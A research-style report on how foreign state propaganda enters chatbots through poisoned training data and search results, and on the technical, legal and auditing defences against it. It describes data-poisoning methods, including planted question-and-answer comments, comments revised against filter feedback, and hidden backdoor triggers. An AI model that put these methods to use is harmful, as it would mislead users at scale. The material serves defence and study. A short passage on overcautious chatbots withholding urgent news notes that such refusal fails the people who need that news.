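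*From Panic to Policy* (2024) notes that researchers disagree about whether foreign propaganda works at all, and argues that foreign governments probably understand its effects no better. Researchers could at least measure doubt fairly easily, by asking people how sure they are and whether they think anyone can know the truth, but they have rarely asked these questions after showing people a chatbot's answer about a foreign dispute.

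### From web page to belief

No published study appears to have followed a real planted story from a web page, through a chatbot's answer, to a change in someone's beliefs. Liu, Hong and colleagues got invented posts into chatbots' answers but didn't test readers, while Wack and colleagues tested people who read DCWeekly's articles directly.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) comes closest to testing whether these answers change what people believe. It varied the bias of the search information behind AI answers about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference. But the researchers supplied the biased information themselves, and the subject was a little-known policy rather than a foreign government's story.

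A fuller test could start with a false claim that chatbots already repeat, such as the capture of Volnoye. Researchers would save real answers and show them to one group of participants. Other groups would see the same answers without the claim, the original article labelled as state media, or nothing about Volnoye. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026) made a similar comparison by showing Americans videos labelled as Chinese state media, videos by TikTok influencers, or material unrelated to China. Researchers running the new test would have to question participants again some weeks later, because the effects in other experiments faded. They would then have to correct the false claim, as the conspiracy study did with a second conversation. The test would give a value for d, but q would still have to come from the companies' logs.

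## Which technical defences work?

Developers can easily keep a known propaganda site out of a training set or a chatbot's search results. There is much less evidence that this makes the answers more accurate. Other sites often carry the same stories, and blocking a site does not add reliable sources on topics that have few. Some newer methods change how much weight a model gives to each page it finds. They look promising, but researchers have tested them only on short, invented texts.

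### Filtering the training data of a European model

*TildeOpen LLM* gives the most detailed account of removing state propaganda before training. It describes a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages from the Latvian company Tilde. Tilde trained the model on 2 trillion tokens, mostly from public web collections. One of these is FineWeb-2, in which Li and colleagues found millions of state media pages.

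The developers first removed whole websites. They examined the 300 most frequent domains in each language and blocked sites that appeared on public lists or on their own list. The blocked sites included the Pravda network, Russian outlets that the European Union has banned, and others that Latvia's media regulator has restricted. A domain blocklist takes very little computation because the software only compares addresses, and it works the same way in every language.

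The Russian text that remained still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so the developers also filtered it by topic. They sorted the text into 200 clusters using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups documents whose words tend to occur together. They removed the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which held about 5 per cent of the Russian documents. That left 77.5 billion tokens of Russian, nearly eight times as much as they had in Latvian.

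A topic filter can catch propaganda on a site that no list includes, but it can't distinguish between texts by what they say about a topic. A Ukrainian journalist's report in Russian on the siege of Mariupol uses similar vocabulary to a Russian ministry's account, so the filter would probably remove both. A slanted article about gas prices could remain. Russian propaganda in Polish or English on an unlisted site could also remain, because the developers filtered only Russian-language text by topic. They acknowledge that with such strict filtering the model may lose social and cultural nuance, for example from forums.

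Nobody knows whether the filters changed TildeOpen's answers. To find out, its developers would have had to train a second model without the filters and compare the two (an ablation). Training the first took about 1.5 million hours of processor time, and they didn't have the resources to repeat it. They also didn't test for political bias, because the standard tests don't exist in Latvian, Estonian and most of the model's other languages. They warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda.

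A smaller ablation would have cost far less. Graf and colleagues trained each of their 1.3-billion-parameter models in about nine hours on four servers. A developer could train two models of that size, one with the filters and one without, and at least see whether the difference is large, though the result might not hold for a model more than twenty times bigger.

### What blocklists miss

A blocklist of websites would miss much propaganda. Only 12 per cent of the documents that matched Chinese state text in Waight and colleagues' study came from known government or news domains.

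The same problem affects Russian propaganda. In January 2024, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, searched Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo for twenty recurring Russian narratives in nine languages. They then tested a blocklist, combined from four public lists, on the 2,183 results. Trained coders read the pages and judged that 388, or 18 per cent, supported the narrative searched for. The blocklist missed most of these because many were on mainstream sites. News outlets supplied 60 per cent of all the pages, and about a fifth of these news pages supported a narrative.

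Software that reads the text does better. The best of four language models reached an F1 score of 0.73. This score combines precision (P), the share of flagged pages that really support a narrative, with recall (R), the share of supporting pages that the software flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If precision and recall were both 0.73, the model would find about 283 of the 388 pages, miss 105 and wrongly flag another 105. The smaller models flagged too many pages because they misclassified writing about a narrative as writing that endorsed it. A developer can easily afford to run a large model over the few pages a search returns, but not over billions of training documents.

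People also find the task difficult. The coders disagreed on 25 per cent of the pages about whether Russia's economy can prosper under sanctions, but on only 5 per cent of the pages about whether the Ukrainian army has a Nazi ideology. A filter will probably be most reliable on concrete claims and least reliable on matters of interpretation, where deleting a page is also hardest to justify.

These results give reason to doubt a much stronger claim by NewsGuard, which sells data for such filters. Its *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) claims that guardrails "completely" detoxify models containing planted disinformation. But a filter built from known sites and stories can't recognise a newly invented story.

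Developers could also search for copied wording instead of web addresses. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) describes a collection of more than 15 million Pravda articles from 88 websites in 47 languages. Because the network only republishes other people's material, a search for its wording would also find the same posts on sites unconnected to Pravda. The search would produce some false alarms, since a newspaper may quote an official statement to criticise it.

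In languages with little text, blocking whole outlets is expensive. Li and colleagues' list of state media has 1,183 web addresses from 173 countries. Their figures show roughly what a developer would lose by removing every outlet with the "controlled" label from FineWeb-2:

| Language | State media's share of pages | Share of those from controlled outlets | Share of all pages lost |
|---|---|---|---|
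| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Kazakh | 5.3% | 68.0% | 3.6% |

News agencies publish a lot of correctly spelled, up-to-date prose, which the developer of a Kazakh model can't easily replace. A blocklist made from these labels would also block Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, because they were reclassified in 2025. The original database has seven levels of control, so a developer could keep most of the pages and use fewer from the most tightly controlled outlets.

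### Copies, comments and older versions of a page

TildeOpen's developers also removed near-copies. Their software split each paragraph into overlapping sequences of five words and treated the paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its sequences had already appeared elsewhere. This should remove most copies of an article that thirty newspapers print word for word.

Rewording can defeat the method. A paragraph of twenty words contains 16 five-word sequences. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them and leaves 11 matches, so the software still discards the paragraph. Changing two words that are far enough apart alters ten and leaves six matches, so the software keeps the paragraph.

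Deduplication does not catch translated copies of a text. One long Estonian medical text appeared three times in TildeOpen's Estonian data, twice in its translation data and again in other languages. When the developers gave the finished model the first half of the text, its continuation noticeably resembled the second half. The developers also repeated text in smaller languages to balance it against the larger ones. The model trained on the Latvian data about 2.35 times, including any propaganda that the filters had missed.

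Graf and colleagues found that deduplication made no difference to planted comments, but their software compared whole pages, so the same comment under a thousand different recipes would count as a thousand different pages. Comparing paragraphs, as TildeOpen's developers did, might catch the repetition.

They propose three further defences but tested none of them. Developers could remove readers' comments when extracting a page's text, or put them through a stricter filter. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare each page with a copy from an earlier crawl and treat new comments as suspicious.

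Removing comments would be the most thorough of these defences, but people write informally in comments, and a small language may have little other informal text. Comparing page snapshots would expose a sudden burst of comments under an old article. But a new website has no earlier snapshot to compare, and most new comments are legitimate.

Rewriting web pages with a language model left about two thirds of Graf and colleagues' planted claims in place, but only 34.3 per cent of the texts kept their question-and-answer format. Losing that format may help the defence, because planted text without conversational labels had almost no effect on the larger models after post-training. Researchers would have to train a model on the rewritten pages to check this.

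Developers of open models publish their filters, so a propagandist can test material against them before posting it, though this may help less than it seems. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' output as feedback, the comments did not survive filtering significantly more often, probably because the filters evaluate whole pages rather than comments alone.

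### Repairing and testing the model

Ordinary post-training undid much of the damage that harmful text had done to models in Graf and colleagues' experiments, and training on true statements did the same in Tian and Rizoiu's. DFRLab is therefore too pessimistic when it writes that once harmful text is in a model's weights, the only remedy is to train the model again from scratch. However, the repairs were incomplete. Tian and Rizoiu also knew exactly which facts needed correcting, and a developer who doesn't know what propaganda a model has absorbed can't write the corrections.

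Adapting a model to a country doesn't automatically make it resistant to a hostile neighbour's propaganda. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared Google's Gemma 3 with three models built from it: Lapa and MamayLM for Ukrainian, and Saiga for Russian. They asked each model about ten subjects, including Crimea and the killings in Bucha, in Ukrainian, Russian and English. The model had to divide 100 per cent between two opposing positions on each subject.

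A Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian narratives least when the questions were in Russian, while Saiga rejected them most strongly. Kamińska and Klynina conclude that the content and languages of the training text and the format of the question mattered more than which country a model was meant for. The study covered ten subjects and made the models choose between percentages, so it is weak evidence of how they would answer ordinary questions. But it does suggest that a Ukrainian developer who tests a model only in Ukrainian could miss its worst answers.

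Comparing a language model's answers across languages is a practical way to find where it is vulnerable to foreign influence. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga did this for Latvia's parliamentary election of October 2026. Over ten weeks, it put 54 questions to four AI services in Latvian, Russian and English and collected 18,263 answers. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that 34.6 per cent of the Russian answers cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8 per cent of the English answers and 4 per cent of the Latvian ones. For sources that such states owned directly, the figures were 17.8 per cent in Russian, 6.6 per cent in English and 1.4 per cent in Latvian.

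The comparison revealed a large difference without anyone having to decide which answers were true. For the same reason, it can't show whether the Russian answers were wrong, and it would miss a slant that appeared in all three languages. Removing the difference wouldn't prove that a model was accurate either, since the most consistent answers in Li and colleagues' experiment on disputed territories agreed least with Wikipedia.

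Backdoors are harder to find because the tester doesn't know the trigger. TildeOpen's vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, which can form more than 2,000 trillion different sequences of three, far too many to try. Researchers can instead look inside the model. Some located censorship in Qwen2.5 by comparing its internal activity with that of an earlier version. This method requires a suitable earlier version and some text that sets off the hidden behaviour, and it isn't much use against ordinary propaganda.

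### Blocking sites in search results

A developer can block a site from a chatbot's search with immediate effect and reverse the block just as fast. The Global Disinformation Index tested this on Claude with a blocklist of 191 sites and questions about data voids. The listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the blocklist, and for one answer with it.

The block made no detectable difference to what Claude concluded. Of the 34 answers in each set, 10 agreed with the contested claim in one and 13 in the other. The gap is 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 22 points if we treat the answers as independent. The block could therefore have helped considerably, had no effect or made things worse. The test would have needed nearly 300 answers in each set to have a good chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 30 to 20 per cent.

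A small effect would not be surprising. If a block removes TASS, the search may return another site that copied its story, and on a subject like Tolvane there may be nothing better to return. The reader could be worse off, since many people recognise TASS as a Russian state agency but would not know whether to trust the other site.

Blocking sites that impersonate newspapers or exist only to copy propaganda is still worthwhile, since answers lose nothing without them. Developers evidently don't always use blocks, because Euronews reported in July 2026 that models were still citing the sanctioned Foundation to Battle Injustice.

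### Counting copies once

Schuster and colleagues offer the best evidence for changing how a model uses the pages it has found. In one experiment, 13 models had to choose between a government agency's version of a fact and a version from social media users. The researchers presented the social media version in three ways:

| How the models saw the social media version | Average shift towards it |
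|---|---|
| Twice, under two users' names | 33.9 points |
| Twice, under the same user's name | 30.0 points |
| Once, with two users' names above it | 6.2 points |

The models switched to the social media version when they saw the text twice, even if it came from the same person both times. When they saw it once with two names, they still preferred the government agency's version. A chatbot could therefore merge copies of a story into one passage, with a list of the sites that carried it, before the model reads them. This is simple with identical tables but harder with news articles, because the software has to recognise reworded copies without discarding a reporter's independent account of the same event.

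Instructing the models to ignore repetition helped but usually wasn't enough, so Schuster and colleagues also trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to resist it. They used two copies of the model. The teacher stayed unchanged and saw each pair of conflicting tables once. The student saw the pair both without repetition (U) and with one table repeated (R). Training then minimised

L = 0.2 × D(teacher on U, student on U) + 0.8 × D(teacher on U, student on R)

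where D measures how far apart the two copies' answer probabilities are. The first term preserves the model's ordinary preferences between sources, and the second penalises it for changing its answer when text appears twice.

Training a model on pairs of tables and instructing it to consider credibility cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2 per cent. In the comparison with that largest reduction, the model kept 72.5 per cent of its original preference for a government source over an unattributed one. The training is cheap because it used only 1,500 pairs of tables. Schuster and colleagues don't know whether it would work on real articles or in languages other than English.

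### Source labels and unconfirmed claims

Labelling each retrieved page with its owner is also easy, but it could backfire. The models in Schuster and colleagues' study preferred any named source to an unnamed one, and government agencies most of all, so the label "Ministry of Defence" might make a false claim of victory more convincing to a model. A better label would add that the ministry's country is fighting the war. Schuster and colleagues point out that no ranking of sources is right in every context and that political interests can capture institutions. A preference for government sources also doesn't help a model judge a border dispute, because each side's government has an official position.

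A developer could also train a chatbot not to affirm a claim when the only sources it finds have a stake in that claim. The chatbot would report who makes the claim and whether anyone independent has confirmed it, and otherwise leave the question open. Claude's answer about Volnoye did this, while Mistral's answers only sometimes included a similar warning.

Many models would need training for this. Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" to the question, which nothing in the two tables could settle. Seven of the 13 models gave that option a probability below 5 per cent, while the most cautious model gave it 59 per cent.

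An overly cautious chatbot can also withhold news that people need. Governments are often the first to announce true and urgent news, such as an evacuation order, and people in a border district may need it before a foreign newspaper has confirmed it. A chatbot would still help them if it gave the source and time of the announcement instead of refusing to answer.

### Who decides what counts as propaganda?

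Critics object that filtering makes the developer a judge of political truth, and some of the material in these studies supports them. Tonneau and colleagues' collection includes the narratives that Western media censor important information and that sanctions against Russia mainly harm the European Union. Many people with no connection to Russia believe one or both. A filter that removed every page supporting these narratives would remove ordinary political opinion along with propaganda.

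Tests of how well models resist propaganda can also penalise true statements. The government-sponsored Estonian Language Institute has ranked models by how well they avoid taking positions on topics that Russia "uses in its strategic narratives", according to Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). Governments also use true statements in their propaganda, so a model could lose points for agreeing with one if the scoring followed that description literally.

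People who compile blocklists have become political targets. The encyclopedia article *Global Disinformation Index* says the organisation has received money from the British foreign office and from companies that license its exclusion list. It also says the Washington Examiner, a conservative American outlet, criticised the organisation in 2023. The United States later barred its chief executive, Clare Melford, from entering the country. In July 2026 the organisation welcomed a federal court's decision to suspend the policy behind the ban.

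Defenders of filtering reply that an unfiltered training set isn't neutral either, because it favours whoever publishes most and allows crawlers, and that developers already discard most of the web for other reasons. This is true, but it shows only that developers have to choose what to include, not that any particular filter is fair.

TildeOpen's developers defend their domain blocks as a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice, because European law bans certain Russian outlets and the EU's General Court upheld the ban in 2022. This leaves the decision to a government. Chinese developers also obey the law when they filter their training data, so whether the law is good and can be challenged in court matters more than whether the filtering is legal.

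Their argument for the topic filter doesn't require them to decide which account of the war is true. Russians can go to prison for up to 15 years for publicly opposing the war, so the Russian web exaggerates how widely Russians support it. But the filter also removes what Russian opponents of the war managed to publish, and a model trained on the Russian web already has too little of that text.

The developers haven't applied the principle consistently, either. They write that their other languages, which include Hungarian, Serbian and Turkish, come from places where people can express a range of views. But all or nearly all of the state media pages from Hungary, Serbia and Turkey are labelled as controlled in Li and colleagues' data. State outlets are only part of the press in those countries, so text from there is probably much less one-sided than text from Russia, but it would still have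 been worth checking.

Blocking sites for deceptive conduct is easier to justify than filtering opinions. Outsiders can verify that a site invents its journalists, hides its owner or copies a newspaper's design, whatever they think of its politics. A developer can publish its blocklist with reasons and unblock any site listed by mistake. Attributing openly published opinions and official positions is usually better than deleting them, because readers can then judge the source.

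### Where could a small team start?

A team building a model for a contested region should write its test before choosing filters. It could collect 60 claims about the region, some true, some false and some unresolved, and include claims from every government involved. Writing a neutral and a leading question about each claim, in three languages, and asking each version five times would produce 1,800 answers. Native speakers should score at least a sample and record separately whether the model presented a claim as true, repeated it with a warning, rejected it or refused to answer.

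The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that the Estonian test put 75 questions in three languages to 60 models and scored each answer from 1 to 5. The Institute of the Estonian Language's *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu* makes the data behind its rankings freely available.

Anthropic's Claude models ranked first, but a Claude model had done the scoring. Although experts from Propastop had validated it, a team would be wise to add a second judge from another company. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus also ranked near the top. This is good evidence that it resists Russian narratives, but doesn't show whether it resists Chinese ones, so each team needs test questions about the governments that matter to its users.

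The next step is to run the test on the unmodified base model. The team should then change the search system, which is quicker and cheaper than retraining the model. It could block impostor sites, merge copied stories, label the parties to a dispute and require attribution for unconfirmed claims. It should introduce these changes one at a time and repeat the test after each, so it can tell which one helped.

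If the team also trains the model, it should remove legally banned and copycat sites from the training data, check for duplicate paragraphs, and have local people read the sample answers about their own country. This last check would probably have caught the wrong national day given by Academia Sinica's chatbot. Training two small models, one with a topic filter and one without, would give an early indication of the filter's effect.

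The test includes true claims to catch overcorrection. If a filter makes the model reject the neighbouring government's true statements as well as its false ones, the team should loosen the filter.

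## What can governments and outside monitors do?

The European Union has gone further than most governments in regulating what chatbots pass on to users. Its ban on Russian state media probably covers a chatbot that reproduces a banned article, though no court appears to have ruled on this. Restrictions on Chinese models mostly protect official data and do little to change what the public reads. Outside monitors can test chatbots' answers, but only the companies know how many people see the bad answers.

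### Does the EU's ban on Russian media cover chatbots?

On 1 March 2022, days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU adopted Regulation 2022/350, which prohibits "operators" from broadcasting content from listed Russian outlets or helping others broadcast it. The list started with RT and Sputnik and had grown to 32 outlets by mid-2025, according to *Defending Democracy*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. The list did not include the state news agency TASS. Lithuania and Estonia have also banned some outlets that the EU hasn't.

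The regulation is older than ChatGPT and doesn't mention chatbots. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) on the ban doesn't mention them either, but it defines broadcasting to include any online distribution to an audience and lists search engines among the services that must comply. It also allows objective reporting to include extracts from banned outlets.

In July 2026, the Court of Justice of the EU interpreted the word "operator" very broadly in its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber)* (2026). German prosecutors had accused three people of posting RT Germany videos on a blog four times in 2023. The website was free to read and had raised about €60,000 in donations over 16 months. The court ruled that the ban on RT Germany content applies to anyone "directly or indirectly responsible" for making it available to the public, whether or not they earn money from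 it and however little they post.

A company that runs a chatbot fits this definition fairly easily. It is less clear when an answer counts as a banned outlet's content. The table gives the most likely reading of the law, but a court might read it differently.

| What the chatbot does | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Reproduces an RT article when a user asks for it | Very probably |
| Summarises an RT article and links to it | Probably, since the link helps people reach banned content |
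| Quotes a sentence from RT to explain why it is false | Probably not, if the allowance for objective reporting extends to chatbots |
| Repeats RT's claim in its own words, from another source | Probably not, since the ban covers content and not claims |
| Cites a Russian outlet that isn't on the list | No, unless national law bans the outlet |

EU sanctions law also protects people who didn't know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking it. A developer could use this defence if its chatbot unexpectedly quoted RT, but could hardly use it once a published test had shown the chatbot quoting RT.

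Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group, has published such a test. The Insider, an independent Russian news outlet, reports that in June and August 2026 RSF asked chatbots for material from sanctioned outlets. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied summaries, links and word-for-word excerpts, often without mentioning the sanctions. Gemini and Vibe, Mistral's chatbot, supplied the material only after repeated requests. Meta AI was the only chatbot to refuse, which shows that a company can comply with the sanctions. RSF asked for the banned material, so its test doesn't show how often people come across it by accident.

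RSF wants the EU to investigate, but member states are responsible for enforcing sanctions, and they have struggled to do so even against ordinary websites. *Holding the line*, an investigation by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found that the listed outlets were still largely accessible across the EU three years after the ban began.

The EU can also freeze an organisation's assets and forbid anyone to give it money or other resources. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/2642* (2024) created a separate set of sanctions for Russia's destabilising activities abroad. Reuters' *EU imposes sanctions on two Russian entities* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the EU sanctioned Euromore, a media platform, and Pravfond, a Russian foundation that it accuses of reinforcing Kremlin disinformation through its legal and analytical work.

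In the Commission's view, publishing the work of a group whose assets are frozen can amount to giving it resources, even if the publisher charges nothing, because the group can turn the attention into money. The Commission wrote this about an older sanctions list, with video and music platforms in mind. If the same reasoning applies to chatbots, a developer could break the law by showing users articles from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, even though the foundation isn't a broadcaster.

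### Search duties for ChatGPT

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, deals with the risks of a whole service rather than single answers. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It will have to assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses, including risks to elections and public security and the spread of illegal content. Sanctioned material should count as illegal content, because the DSA's definition covers anything that breaks EU law. Fines can reach 6 per cent of a company's annual worldwide turnover, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in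 the EU*.

ChatGPT's DSA designation rests on its search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say it is unsettled whether the duties also cover answers that ChatGPT gives without searching. They argue that OpenAI should have to assess those too, because the chat function is a system related to search. If the Commission disagrees, OpenAI will have to look for retrieval poisoning but could ignore what its models learned in training.

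Other chatbots come under the DSA by different routes or not at all. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* cites a Commission source who said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is part of X. X already has the extra duties. A chatbot built for Latvia, which has fewer than two million people, will never reach the threshold of 45 million users, even if it repeats a lot of propaganda.

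### What the AI Act asks of developers

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release a new general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training data. The Commission's template asks for the largest websites that the company's own crawler visited, but a company that used Common Crawl can name the archive without listing the sites in it. A reader of that company's summary therefore wouldn't learn whether any of Pravda's forty thousand pages remained in the training data after filtering.

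The Act has stricter rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of the number of calculations is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For the Latvian model TildeOpen, that is

6 × 30 billion × 2 trillion = 3.6 × 10²³

This is enough to make it a general-purpose model under the Commission's guidelines, which use 10²³ as a rough minimum, but it is less than 4 per cent of the level at which the stricter rules begin. Teams that adapt somebody else's model usually have even fewer obligations. Under the guidelines, they count as the provider of a new model only if their additional training uses more than a third of the original computation. Most localised models built from Qwen or Llama will use much less than that.

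Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to do so and lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that every signatory must examine. The code's description of manipulation fits a chatbot that tries to persuade large numbers of people, like the one in Velez and colleagues' experiment, better than one that repeats a planted page. The Commission has been able to fine developers under these rules only since August 2026.

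### Restrictions on DeepSeek

Governments restricted DeepSeek soon after its chatbot became popular in January 2025, mainly because the app sends users' data to China. Taiwan told government agencies not to use it. Australia banned its products from federal government systems and devices. Texas was the first of several American states to ban it from state-owned devices, and US federal bodies including NASA and the Navy told their staff to avoid it.

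In Europe, data protection authorities acted first. In January 2025, Italy's authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. In June, Berlin's asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their German stores. The Czech government banned the use of DeepSeek in state administration in July.

These measures are reasonable protection for official documents and personal data, but they are poorly suited to countering propaganda. A Taiwanese teacher whose school has blocked the app can still use it at home. Removing the app from an app store doesn't stop other companies from building the model's weights into products with different names. Running the weights on a local server protects the data but doesn't remove the censorship.

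A government worried about political slant could require every chatbot it buys, foreign or domestic, to pass a test like the Estonian Language Institute's in the languages its citizens speak. This rule would also catch a local model with a foreign slant, like the one Academia Sinica had to take down.

### Testing chatbots during elections

Elections are a good time for outside audits because many people have the same questions, and most of the answers can be checked. Greene and Shapiro have adapted their automated audit of Kremlin narratives to Taiwan's local elections of November 2026. As of early December, they were still working with Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese group that studies Chinese influence, to measure how often models repeated narratives linked to the Chinese Communist Party during the campaign.

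Taipei Times (2024) reports that before Taiwan's presidential election of January 2024, Doublethink Lab found Chinese disinformation that portrayed the governing party as likely to start a war Taiwan couldn't win, and the United States as interested only in Taiwan's semiconductors. Auditors will find such narratives harder to score than false claims about how to vote. Many Taiwanese voters distrust the United States for reasons unrelated to Chinese influence, so a model that describes this distrust isn't necessarily repeating propaganda. There is more cause for concern if the model presents the suspicions behind it as established fact.

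The main advantage of automating an audit is speed. The false accusation against the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico reached chatbots within a day, while voters could still act on it. An audit that generates its own questions from new propaganda could detect a story like this during the campaign, whereas people scoring answers by hand may need weeks.

ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (September 2026) examined whether six models, including DeepSeek's, gave American voters accurate answers in English and Spanish. For each of ten states, it used 15 ordinary questions about how, when and where to vote, and five about past controversies or disputed claims. It also assessed the models' sources and how well they handled unverified claims, and compared results between the two languages. Most of the study has nothing to do with foreign influence, but election rules differ by state and sometimes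 by county, which leaves the kind of gaps in reliable information that a propagandist could fill.

The 2,400 answers equal 20 questions × 10 states × 2 languages × 6 models, so the researchers recorded one answer to each question per state from each model in each language. Each model therefore gave 200 answers in English and 200 in Spanish. If about a quarter of the answers are wrong and errors are independent, the difference between the two languages has a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points for one model and 3 for all six together. The audit can detect a large language gap in a single chatbot and a fairly small one across all six. It has only 20 answers in each language for one model in one state, which is too few to say much about, for example, how Grok treats Spanish speakers in Arizona.

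### What auditors still can't see

An audit shows how a chatbot answers the auditor's questions, but not how many people ask similar ones. ISD also considers it impossible to tell from the data available to researchers whether LLM grooming is happening on a large scale.

The DSA may help from January 2027, when, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine, vetted researchers will be able to request internal data from OpenAI if they need it to study systemic risks. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is already using this right to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Researchers could ask OpenAI what share of questions in each language are about the war in Ukraine, without requesting anybody's conversations. Auditors need that figure to estimate how many Europeans receive false answers.

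Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, will have a right only to data that is publicly accessible in ChatGPT's interface. This right is valuable on a social network, where posts are public, but researchers won't learn much from it here because conversations with a chatbot are private. Both rights are for studying risks in the EU, so Doublethink Lab can't use them to study voters in Taiwan.

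Britain doesn't yet have an equivalent of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) for AI systems. *A system under strain* (2026), a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, recommends using the country's Data (Use and Access) Act to give independent researchers access to platforms' data. It also recommends that companies running large AI systems assess the systemic risks, as the DSA requires, and tell users what sources the systems use and how uncertain an answer is.

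Companies could fix two problems with outside audits without using users' data. Siskind's team got very different links from the public apps than from the developer API, and OpenAI replaced the model partway through the team's audit. Test accounts that behave exactly like the public app, but record the model version and every page the chatbot opens, would solve both problems. Greene and Shapiro want businesses to pay for independent audit tools, which they say would cost very little compared with what businesses spend on AI. They build such tools, so they have an interest in this, but they are probably right about the cost.

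### Paying for reliable text

Governments can also add accurate text in languages that have little of it. The training data for *TildeOpen LLM* contained 397.4 billion unique tokens of English, but only 9.8 billion of Latvian, 0.5 billion of Maltese and 0.3 billion of Irish. If a public broadcaster opened an archive of 100,000 articles with 500 tokens each, those 50 million tokens would increase the Irish text by 17 per cent, the Latvian text by 0.5 per cent and the English text by about 0.01 per cent.

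European governments already support such models with computing power. Tilde trained its model on LUMI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Finland. Governments could also provide digitised newspapers, parliamentary debates and court records for training, which many national libraries already hold.

More text in a language doesn't help much if none of it covers the disputed subject. Suppose the training data contains 200 false articles about the vote in Tolvane and three accurate ones, making 99 per cent of the text on the subject false. If a local history project published 100 more accurate pages, the false share would fall to 66 per cent. It would take about 1,800 accurate pages, more than most villages could write about themselves, to reduce it to 10 per cent, and Churina and colleagues' models still gave some false answers at that level.

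Retrieval makes the task much easier, because a chatbot that searches the web may need only one good page. The page has to match the question, so the district council should publish one headed "Did Tolvane vote to join another country in 1991?" and answer the question in the first sentence. This would take an afternoon and would help with existing chatbots as soon as search engines found the page.

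A chatbot also needs to tell which pages are reliable. Ukrainian civil society groups publish "white lists" of accurate media outlets, and government bodies list outlets with ties to the Kremlin, according to DFRLab. Developers could use such lists to rank search results. Full Fact similarly suggests requiring large services to make high-quality information more prominent during elections and emergencies, under published criteria.

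None of this works if the best publishers keep crawlers out. Publishers can set different terms for different crawlers, since OpenAI, for one, uses separate crawlers for search and for training. A newspaper could admit the search crawler in return for a visible link and sell access to the training crawler. It could also release articles for free after a year or two, when they have lost most of their commercial value but are still useful for training. Public broadcasters have the least reason to refuse, because taxpayers have already paid for their work, and governments could make open archives a condition of funding. AI answers may still draw readers away from them, so a link to the original article is a reasonable minimum.

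### Who checks the governments?

Banning an outlet removes its accurate reports along with its propaganda, and makes it harder for people to see for themselves what another government is claiming. Russian officials accuse the EU of curbing free expression, which isn't very persuasive from a government that imprisons critics of its war, but Europeans can make the same objection more credibly. Taiwan has as much reason as anyone to fear foreign disinformation, yet in 2022, after concerns about free speech, it withdrew a proposal to make social media platforms police their content.

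Supporters of the EU's ban reply that it applies to outlets the Russian leadership controls, not to opinions, that courts can review it, and that the EU intends to lift it once the aggression and propaganda stop. That is a reasonable defence of blocking RT's own channels, but it is less convincing when the ban is applied to individuals. Under German law, people who post banned videos face between three months and five years in prison, and at least a year if they do it professionally. A strict reading of the ban could also stop a chatbot from telling a student what RT reported about Bucha. An answer that names the outlet, mentions the sanctions and quotes only what it needs would serve the ban's purpose without hiding what Russia says.

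Restrictions on foreign models can also serve commercial interests. Every office that gives up DeepSeek is a potential customer for an American company, and the US commerce secretary didn't help to dispel suspicion of a commercial motive when he boasted about American dominance in a statement on a safety evaluation. American officials, for their part, complain that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) targets American companies. One way to judge such rules is to ask whether they would apply to a domestic company that did the same thing. The DSA's threshold of 45 million users would, since it doesn't depend on where a company is based, whereas a ban that names a single Chinese company would not. A government can still defend such a ban by pointing to Chinese law on access to data.

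A government that pays for most of the new text in a small language would become the kind of institution that Waight and colleagues expect to influence models most. Even if it never published a falsehood, it might leave out its own failures. Independent bodies such as libraries and universities should therefore decide what to publish, and original records are safer than newly written accounts. For Tolvane, that would mean releasing everything in the district archive from 1991, including any petition from villagers who did want to join the country next door.
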